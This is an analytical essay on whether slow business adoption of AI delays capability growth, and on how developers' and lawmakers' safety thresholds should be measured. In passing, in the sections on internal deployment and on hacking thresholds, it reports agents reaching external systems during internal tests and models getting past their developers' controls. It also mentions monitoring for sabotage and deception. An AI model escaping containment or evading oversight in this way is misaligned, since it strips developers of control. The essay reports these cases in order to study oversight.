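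These dates already look too late. Whitfill and colleagues started from horizons that doubled every seven months, and OpenAI raised its spending plan by more than 40% between February and July 2026. If models now manage a working week and horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, month-long tasks are about two doublings away. Reaching them would take seven months, or 13 months if growth in computing power fell today from fivefold to 2.5-fold. The delay would be six months instead of four years, mainly because models are already close to managing month-long tasks.

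Other forecasters also expect a slowdown. Ord predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord*. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that scaling that would take six years at today's pace would take 20 to 25. Such warnings have been premature before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once suggested that a slowdown "may have already begun", but developers have kept multiplying their computing power.

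Slow adoption is only one possible cause of these slowdowns. Larger projects also take longer to build, and Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and use. The two causes reinforce each other, because investors prefer to expand in steps and see how much each step earns before funding the next. If it takes an extra year to learn what customers will pay, every step could take longer.

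### What models learn from being used

A model used at work could learn things that no training set contains, such as which of a wholesaler's customers always rounds down. But today's models lose most of what they learn this way when a session ends, so they would retain little more if adoption were faster.

That would change if models learned on the job. Patel describes a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could work and send what they learned back to a central model. Patel expects diminishing returns even then. The first 1,000 consulting agents would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth would probably learn little new.

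Patel suspects that the returns would follow a power law. If each tenfold increase in working agents halved the remaining mistakes, for example, a developer with half as many agents would have only about 23% more mistakes. Patel also notes that earlier sources of feedback, such as users' chats, have given no developer a lasting lead.

Developers mostly make their own substitutes for experience. They build simulated workplaces and, according to Millidge, spend billions of dollars paying doctors and other experts to write questions and sample answers. If practice on these tasks carries over to other tasks, as Amodei hopes, developers miss little useful experience when adoption is slow. If it doesn't, they need separate practice for each kind of work. The diminishing returns that Patel expects from more experience won't help them then, because a model learns very little about nursing from a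 million agents doing consulting.

The loss would be greatest where few firms use AI and simulations are poor, as they long were for driving. Simulations and expert answers cost money, so developers with less revenue would also get less practice from those.

### What customers pay for

Customers influence which abilities developers improve. According to Hindustan Times, much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Ord points out that the training behind many recent gains covers only abilities that have checkable results and that the industry cares about enough to train heavily. Programming meets both conditions, while nursing meets neither very well.

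Customer demand can slow AI research or speed it up. Patel observes that an AI doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides to automate AI research, so a developer that trains models to make them is spending effort on something other than research. Customers who use AI for programming, however, pay for a skill that the research needs. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", by which he means AI that improves AI.

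If hospitals and law firms adopt AI slowly, it may stay weaker at medicine and law without its research skills falling behind. Automated research could come sooner if developers concentrate on the programmers who already pay them. Losing those programmers as customers would set back automated research far more than slow adoption in every other field.

### When slow adoption would delay capability

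AI developers' income depends on how much customers spend, so it can grow quickly even when the share of firms using AI grows slowly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while the share of firms using AI in Census figures rose by only a few percentage points. Nearly 12,000 organisations now pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. A few thousand heavy users can pay for a great deal of development even if most firms don't use AI, so the slow adoption in the Census figures has probably delayed advances in AI capability very little so far.

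A delay becomes likely if heavy users stop increasing their spending before other firms replace them, and investors then lose patience. Developers must order computing power a year or two ahead, so a disappointing 2027 would mostly reduce their supply in 2028 and 2029. If growth then fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold, each hundredfold step would take roughly six months to two years longer. An ability two such steps away could arrive one to four years later, while one that the next generation of models would have had might hardly be delayed.

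Automated research would weaken the link between money and progress if AI could keep finding better software on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues' model rules this out by assumption. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds a good chance that a shortage of computing power wouldn't prevent it, though the paper is labelled a rough research note. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers expected limits on computing power to slow the growth of horizons somewhat. They also expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which is roughly where they are now.

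Patel made a stronger objection to Amodei. If established companies refused to use a country of geniuses, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies. AI that could do this would earn money without waiting for others to adopt it, but developers would still need customers or patient investors to fund its development.

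## Which kind of milestone safety thresholds should use

A safety threshold is a level at which a developer or a government has decided in advance to take extra precautions. If the threshold is based on AI's effect on the economy, slow adoption also postpones the precautions. If it is based on what AI can do, adoption affects when the precautions begin only through the developer's income and experience.

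### What the developers measure

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and each company gives two ways of reaching it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's are listed under "Critical", the higher of the two levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's are in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

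| Developer | What AI would be able to do | What AI would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | AI capabilities improve twice as fast, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part |
| Google DeepMind | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI progress is substantially faster than its historical rate |
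| OpenAI | Outperform human research scientists | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |

The tests in the middle column are based on capabilities. The right-hand column describes effects, but a developer can cause and measure them in its own laboratory. None of the six tests depends on how many other firms use AI, so a developer could meet any of them with a model it never sold.

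Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. It compares the current pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that capabilities have to improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. If half of all progress came from researchers' work and half from extra chips, doubling productivity would make progress only 1.5 times as fast, and productivity would have to triple to double the pace.

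On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, as the policy allows. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model, while a whole company's pace can double through the combined work of many models.

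Anthropic was trying to avoid detecting an acceleration too late. Benchmark scores reveal one only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic admits that it has missed one until after it happened. But a threshold based on expectations is hard for outsiders to check, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing the forecasts for future models. METR calculated that figures in the unredacted August risk report implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such measurements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

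OpenAI's effect-based test would be met even later. It requires OpenAI to produce each generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, or about four weeks, for several months. Each generation must be as large an improvement as o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, was over o1. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built about three such generations before it met the test. OpenAI therefore calls this test a lagging indicator and the superhuman research scientist a leading one. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines "superhuman" in this context, so nobody can tell when the leading indicator has been met. It adds that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

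The companies have also promised very different responses. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. At Anthropic's threshold, the company commits to pursuing goals in its published safety roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Its plans include recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Anthropic can afford to set off its threshold early because doing so doesn't stop its work. OpenAI has much more to lose from a false alarm. (OpenAI's rules may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.)

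### What the laws measure

Lawmakers have mostly chosen quantities that are easier to check. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train it. Training compute is an input, so a developer knows roughly how much it will use before the model exists, and the amount doesn't depend on the model's test scores or sales.

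But developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing power. If software efficiency triples every year, a developer in 2026 would need only about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ calculations to match a 2024 model trained with $10^{25}$. The newer model would be just as capable but well below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model anyway, and one of its criteria is adoption. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

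Illinois SB 315 sets a threshold of $500 million in developer revenue. California's SB 53 uses the same revenue threshold, along with a training compute threshold of $10^{26}$ calculations. Revenue partly tracks adoption, because it grows when more customers buy AI or existing customers use more of it. A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but investors can fund a very capable model long before customers do. For example, a $500 million threshold would have excluded Anthropic in 2023. A developer that used its best model only for its own research might have no revenue at all.

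### Hazards that need few users

If AI lets a small group attack a power grid, it makes little difference whether 5% or 25% of firms use AI for accounting. The attackers need a capable model and access to it, which they can get through a developer's product release or by stealing the model. They can therefore act before most businesses have adopted AI.

Biological weapons require more people, equipment and time, but they don't require other firms to adopt AI. Automated AI research requires adoption only by the developer. For all three hazards, a national adoption figure is very weak evidence of timing, and a government that waited for AI to affect economic growth might act years too late.

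Capability thresholds for these hazards can still be ambiguous. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking includes AI that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted experts who disagreed about whether a model had reached that level. One suggested that, to reach it, the model might have to gain control of the core of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if what the model had already done didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

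OpenAI dealt with a similar uncertainty by acting before it was sure. In August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After gathering more evidence, it concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. Neither decision depended on customers using Astra or on an attack taking place.

OpenAI has since proposed shared capability limits for the industry, based partly on a much more general measure. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word that actually appeared, then over $N$ words

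$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives every correct word a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2. Developers can measure perplexity during training, long before anyone adopts the model. But they can't tell from the score whether the model can build a weapon or deceive its supervisors, so OpenAI would also use other tests.

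### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for protection at deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the protection at deployment. Their guide, AI as Normal Technology, argues that both benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". People can usually intervene at many points between a capability and a disaster. Some of the limits on an AI system's power are also outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model that isn't connected to a bank's payment system can't gain access just by redesigning itself.

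They don't rely on slow adoption to make AI safe, although readers often assume they do. Their economic argument is about how slowly organisations change, while their misuse argument is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They explained the difference in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* and conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

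They propose countering misuse through resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. Against hacking, this means using AI to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying outsiders who report flaws. Against biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker with good instructions still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI.

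Narayanan and Kapoor are much more sceptical of trying to prevent access to dangerous AI. AI has no physical bottleneck that inspectors could monitor the way they monitor enriched uranium, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government trying to prevent access would therefore have to restrict more and more models and research. They regard an intervention as more extraordinary if it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A law that blocked a model's release at a capability threshold would meet the first two conditions, so they would want an unusually strong justification for it.

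They point out that software tools have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and that defenders came to benefit from them. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because many such tools feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, and a person still has to turn the flaw into an attack. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers AI that can both find flaws and turn them into attacks.

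A few months' warning could also help a lot, because defenders do have to get organisations to adopt new protections. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to secure its systems, and a dangerous capability becomes publicly available four months after a developer first has it.

| When the hospital starts | How long it is exposed |
|---|---|
| When the developer first has the capability | 8 months |
| When the capability becomes publicly available | 12 months |
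| Six months after that, once attacks have done measurable damage | 18 months |

Slow adoption therefore makes a capability threshold more valuable for this hazard. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the threshold as a signal to start defending hospitals without agreeing that it should block a model's release. They write that testing before deployment, if done well, could give defenders more time.

### Whether use inside a laboratory counts as deployment

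The argument for protection at deployment depends on what counts as deployment. A developer might run thousands of AI researchers for a year before releasing a product. If deployment means release to customers, protection would start only after this internal research, the most important use of the system.

OpenAI counts use by its own staff as deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, "internal deployment" for employees' practical work, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. Under this definition of deployment, Narayanan and Kapoor's principle covers automated AI research. Anthropic judges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that misaligned models (those with aims their developers didn't intend) are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through customers'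 use.

But some hazards arise even before internal deployment. In 2026, developers' agents reached external computer systems during internal tests, before the models involved were publicly released. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI committed to stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

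Narayanan and Kapoor could count testing as deployment, since it lets a model act. Their principle would then be correct, but it would no longer favour acting later, because developers test models throughout development. Alternatively, they could treat isolation and monitoring as the kind of external limit they recommend. That is a better reply, but they also argue that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard, and models that get past their developers' controls are evidence against that claim.

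Regulation is starting to cover internal use, but unevenly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, even though it defines deployment as making a model available to others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who complains that the framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has since proposed that regulators should be able to block internal training or deployment if the risks are unacceptable.

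### Matching the milestone to the hazard

Hazards differ in how many people have to use AI before the harm occurs:

| Hazard | Who has to use AI | Most useful milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread job loss | Many employers | Impact: employment and wages in exposed occupations |
| Concentration of economic power | Many customers who depend on a few suppliers | Impact: revenue, market share and the difficulty of switching |
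| Errors in hospitals or courts | Each institution that relies on AI | Capability tests before use, then records of harm |
| Biological weapons | A small group with equipment and materials | Capability |
| Cyberattack | A small group or one agent | Capability |
| Automated AI research | The developer | Capability, supported by the pace of progress inside the company |

For job loss, a capability threshold could be badly misleading. In February 2026, the best AI did well on GDPval but failed nearly every project on the Remote Labor Index. A government that had tied support for displaced workers to GDPval would have declared an emergency, while one that had used the Remote Labor Index would have done nothing. Employment figures measure the harm itself. They arrive late, but governments can pay benefits after a person loses a job, and many already have programmes that expand when unemployment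 rises.

Revenue thresholds also work much better for concentration of economic power than for weapons. A developer that supplies half of all firms can raise prices or cut off a competitor, and its revenue is a reasonable sign of that power. But it could gain political power by other means, and market-share figures would not reveal a case like Kokotajlo's faction with a single brilliant adviser.

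Thresholds for automated research should use both capability assessments and measurements of the pace of progress, because each helps make up for the other's weaknesses. Anthropic found in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier capability threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Measuring the pace of progress relies less on judging any one model, but it detects changes late and makes it hard to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips. Wider use of AI for routine business tasks such as invoicing does not improve either measurement.

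### The cost of triggering too early or too late

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Capability thresholds tend to trigger action too early, because a model may pass a test and still cause no harm in practice. Impact thresholds tend to trigger it too late, since some harm has to happen before anyone can measure it.

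Acting early has drawbacks. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, which Amodei considers a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Withholding a model also keeps it from hospitals and others who could use it for defense, and repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real warning.

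For the gravest hazards, though, a small chance of harm can justify these costs. By severe harm, OpenAI means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A precaution that costs $C$ and lowers the probability of a loss $L$ by $\Delta p$ is worth taking if

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

If a delay costs $5 billion and the possible damage is $200 billion, the delay pays for itself if it lowers the probability of that damage by more than 2.5 percentage points. The same $5 billion would be harder to justify against a wave of job losses that might not come for ten years, because governments could spend most of it later, when they knew which workers needed help.

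A threshold can also trigger several responses at different times. When Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its strongest models had reached its earlier research threshold, it began writing sabotage risk reports for them without first deciding whether they had. A developer could take the same approach to automated research. It could tighten security and invite outside evaluators as soon as it can't rule out the capability, and pause further training only if the capability or the acceleration becomes clear. The expensive pause would then require stronger evidence, but the precautions that take longest to put in place would already be under way.

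## How far adoption figures should move a forecast

An observation should change a forecaster's mind only to the extent that one explanation predicted it better than another. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to the shortfall reading and the lag reading, then learns that about 25% of American firms use AI. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{shortfall} \mid \text{figure})}{P(\text{lag} \mid \text{figure})} = \frac{P(\text{shortfall})}{P(\text{lag})} \times \frac{P(\text{figure} \mid \text{shortfall})}{P(\text{figure} \mid \text{lag})}$$

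If such a low figure had an 80% chance under the shortfall reading and a 60% chance under the lag reading, a forecaster who started at 50% on each would now put the odds at 4 to 3 in favor of the shortfall reading. Belief in that reading would rise to only 57%. If the chances were 50% and 10%, the odds would be 5 to 1 and belief would rise to 83%. A forecaster who started at 20% on the shortfall reading would move to 25% in the first case and 56% in the second.

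These chances are made up, but a national adoption rate must be closer to the first case than the second. On the lag reading, firms take years to reorganise, so low adoption is almost as likely as it is on the shortfall reading. To shift the odds by a factor of five, evidence would have to be hard to explain on one of the readings, such as a model that gets no better at a job after six months with a new employee's access and feedback.

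More figures from the same survey don't solve the problem. Anyone who knows August's figure can predict September's fairly well under either reading, so a tenth figure adds almost no evidence to the first nine. A forecaster who treated ten fortnightly Census figures as independent observations, each favouring the shortfall reading by 4 to 3, would wrongly end up 95% sure of it.

### Forecasting the capability and the lag separately

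Both readings can be partly right, so it helps to forecast separately when the capability will arrive and how long its effects will take to follow. Scott Alexander does this in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives the "diffusion gap", the time from that arrival until AI actually does half of those jobs, a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten.

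Adding the two medians gives 2044, but the median date for the impact is probably several years later, because both forecasts have long tails of late dates. Alexander also expects AI to surpass the top human geniuses in most fields about four years after it can do most knowledge work. If so, superhuman AI would probably arrive before human-level AI had finished spreading.

Alexander uses adoption as evidence about the lag. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to spread once they were invaluable for most jobs. AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, so he halves that figure for AI. He bases the capability date mainly on what the models can do.

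The length of the expected lag determines what a forecaster should learn from slow adoption. Suppose two forecasters think a transformative capability is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032, 2036 or 2040. One expects a lag of one, three or five years, and the other expects 20, 30 or 40, with each length equally likely. At the start of 2034, neither has seen a large effect on the economy or has direct evidence of whether the capability exists.

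| | Lag of 1–5 years | Lag of 20–40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Possible dates for the impact | 2029–2045 | 2048–2080 |
| Chance that the capability exists, before looking at the economy | 50% | 50% |
| The same chance after seeing no large effect | 25% | 50% |
| Average capability date, before and after | 2034, then mid-2036 | 2034, unchanged |

The forecaster who expects a short lag can rule out a 2028 arrival, because the effects would have appeared by 2033. A 2032 arrival also becomes less likely, since it would already have had effects if the lag were one year. The other forecaster expected no effects before 2048, so learns nothing about the capability.

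If the economy had instead been transformed by 2034, the first forecaster would conclude that the capability had arrived, and the second would have to abandon the assumption of a long lag. Forecasters who expect a short lag would therefore revise their capability date if the economy changed little, and those who expect a long lag would revise the lag if the economy suddenly boomed.

A third forecaster, who thought the short and long lags equally likely, should revise both forecasts after seeing no effect by 2034, raising the chance of a long lag from 50% to 60% and lowering the chance that the capability exists from 50% to 40%. But if tests had shown that the capability arrived in 2028, the lack of an effect by 2034 would rule out the short lag. Good tests of capability therefore make adoption figures much more informative about the lag.

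### Diffusion as a separate dispute

In a report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe three disputes behind forecasts of AGI: the limits of current methods, how fast capabilities would grow, and how fast AI would spread. They warn against assuming that AI will repeat the decades-long lag of factory electrification. Language models drafted most of the report, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.

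One suggestion is that people should reconsider long timelines if they see AI complete software projects of several weeks on its own or automate more than half of AI research, neither of which is an adoption rate.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to assume that AI had achieved certain results on tests of AI research, then predict by how much progress would accelerate and how society would change. This separated capability from impact, so someone who doubted that AI would achieve those results could still give a useful answer about what would follow.

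### Revenue as a measure of capability

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began using AI developers' revenue to estimate when AI will reach a capability milestone. The milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group fits a curve relating the leading developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, and a rise of that size takes about a year.

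The group expects growth to slow, so it assumes that revenue now grows five- to sevenfold a year. If revenue is $R$, grows by a factor of $g$ each year and would be $R^*$ at the milestone, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln(R^*/R)}{\ln g}$$

The following figures start from Anthropic's reported $65 billion and use invented values for the milestone:

| Assumptions | Wait |
|---|---|
| Milestone at $1 trillion, sixfold growth | 18 months |
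| The same, but current revenue is half as large | 23 months |
| The same as the first row, but growth is threefold | 30 months |
| The same as the first row, but the milestone is at $10 trillion | 34 months |

Halving current revenue moves the forecast date by only five months. Guessing the wrong revenue for the milestone could easily move it more. The same group had declined to extrapolate revenue in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), partly because nobody knew what level would count as AGI. A reply in the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggested using the point when AI for coding earns more than all software engineers combined. But cheap AI could replace the engineers without ever earning that much.

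The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its curve leaves out influences on revenue such as profit margins and how much computing power developers devote to customers. It gives more weight to a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled these programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that the milestone corresponded to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which would take about 21 months.

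A third method uses METR's time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. But they all feed into the same model of AI progress, and the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgement, so the similar dates are only limited evidence that the forecast is right.

Revenue can also be close to a forecast when AI's usefulness is well behind it. A discussion at Second Thoughts cites a comparison in which developers' revenue had reached 80% of what *AI 2027* predicted for that date, while the speed-up from AI had reached only 17%. Revenue later overtook the prediction. The gap was partly because the *AI 2027* team had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting date. Even so, someone who looked only at revenue at the time would have thought the scenario was nearly on schedule.

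### What has changed forecasters' minds

Patel's change of mind in June 2025 is the closest example of an update based on slow adoption. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh on slow AI take-off*, he wrote that trying to make language models useful for his podcast "has extended my timelines". He learned much more about the models' abilities from trying to use them himself than he could have from a count of other firms' subscriptions.

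Other explanations have mixed the two forecasts. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, told The Guardian that many people had lengthened their timelines because they realised how uneven AI's performance was. He added that real-world inertia would delay a complete change in society. Uneven performance is a reason to expect the capability later, and inertia a longer lag.

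Rob Wiblin, a podcaster at 80,000 Hours, moved his forecast the other way, partly because of Anthropic's revenue, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* Twyman also notes that if this revenue kept growing at the same pace, it would equal the world's output by early 2028. Such growth can't continue indefinitely, so how long it lasts matters more than its current rate.

The largest recent changes in forecasts followed METR's finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given the acceleration about a 4% chance. The odds of a rival view that had given it 20% would rise fivefold relative to his, as in the second updating example. Mowshowitz puts the chance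 of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He thinks people should have changed their forecasts by much of this amount months earlier, because the companies had already described the same pace.

Mowshowitz also lists Patel among those who revised their forecasts after the report. In December 2025, Patel had called it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build AGI. Evidence that AI is speeding up research is directly relevant to that belief, while the share of shops using chatbots is barely relevant.

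Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz's summary, also covers their discussion of why revenue growth was slowing when METR said progress had doubled. A forecaster who relied on revenue alone would have pushed the date back that autumn, while Lifland brought his forward by three years.

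### Observations that would separate the four positions

In his debate with Cotra, Narayanan proposed testing worldviews by judging which one best fits many indicators, rather than by asking narrow yes-or-no questions. The table at the end of this section applies that idea to the four positions. Their proponents haven't made predictions for every row, so some entries are inferences from their arguments.

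OpenAI's researchers already use AI that would cost more than many salaries at list prices, so AI spending per worker is informative only at ordinary firms that pay for their AI. Failed pilots are likewise informative only if the firms are well run and gave the AI the access it needed.

The months-long jobs have to include work that a computer can't easily check, because AI may already complete some that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on easy-to-check software tasks are about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then correspond to eight working weeks on the easy-to-check ones. On typical tasks inside AI companies, Redwood Research estimates that the horizon is a third to a half of METR's figure, and it doesn't see the gap widening rapidly. Naam thinks the gap is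 widening every month, because OpenAI's data show horizons on the company's real work growing much more slowly than forecasts predicted.

There is already some evidence for the last row, since METR found the acceleration at Anthropic while only a quarter of American firms used AI. That finding favours Kokotajlo's position, but it doesn't refute Narayanan, who told Cotra that effects on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". The evidence would distinguish between their positions only if the acceleration continued and then had large effects outside the laboratory before most firms had adopted AI.

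| Observation | Abilities are missing (Patel) | Effects are a few years late (Amodei) | Impact takes decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Research is automated first (Kokotajlo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI per worker at the heaviest-using ordinary firms | Levels off far below a salary until models learn on the job | Keeps rising, and other firms follow within a few years | Rises in a few kinds of work, and most firms follow slowly | May stay low while AI companies' own use soars |
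| AI completes months-long jobs unaided, including work that is hard to check | Only after a breakthrough in learning on the job | Within a few years | Possible in tests, but rare for a long time where mistakes are costly | First in AI research, then quickly elsewhere |
| Pilots fail at well-run firms | Often, and at the same tasks as in badly run firms | Less and less, as models improve and firms gain experience | Some succeed, but firms struggle to extend them | Little bearing on when research is automated |
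| Firms built around AI take market share | Little until the missing abilities arrive, then very quickly | Clearly visible within a few years of capable AI | Slowly, one industry at a time | Possibly only after research has been automated |
| Research speeds up greatly without wide adoption | Unlikely to last while models can't learn on the job | Possible, with large revenue soon afterwards | Possible, but effects elsewhere remain gradual | Expected, with dangerous capabilities before wide adoption |
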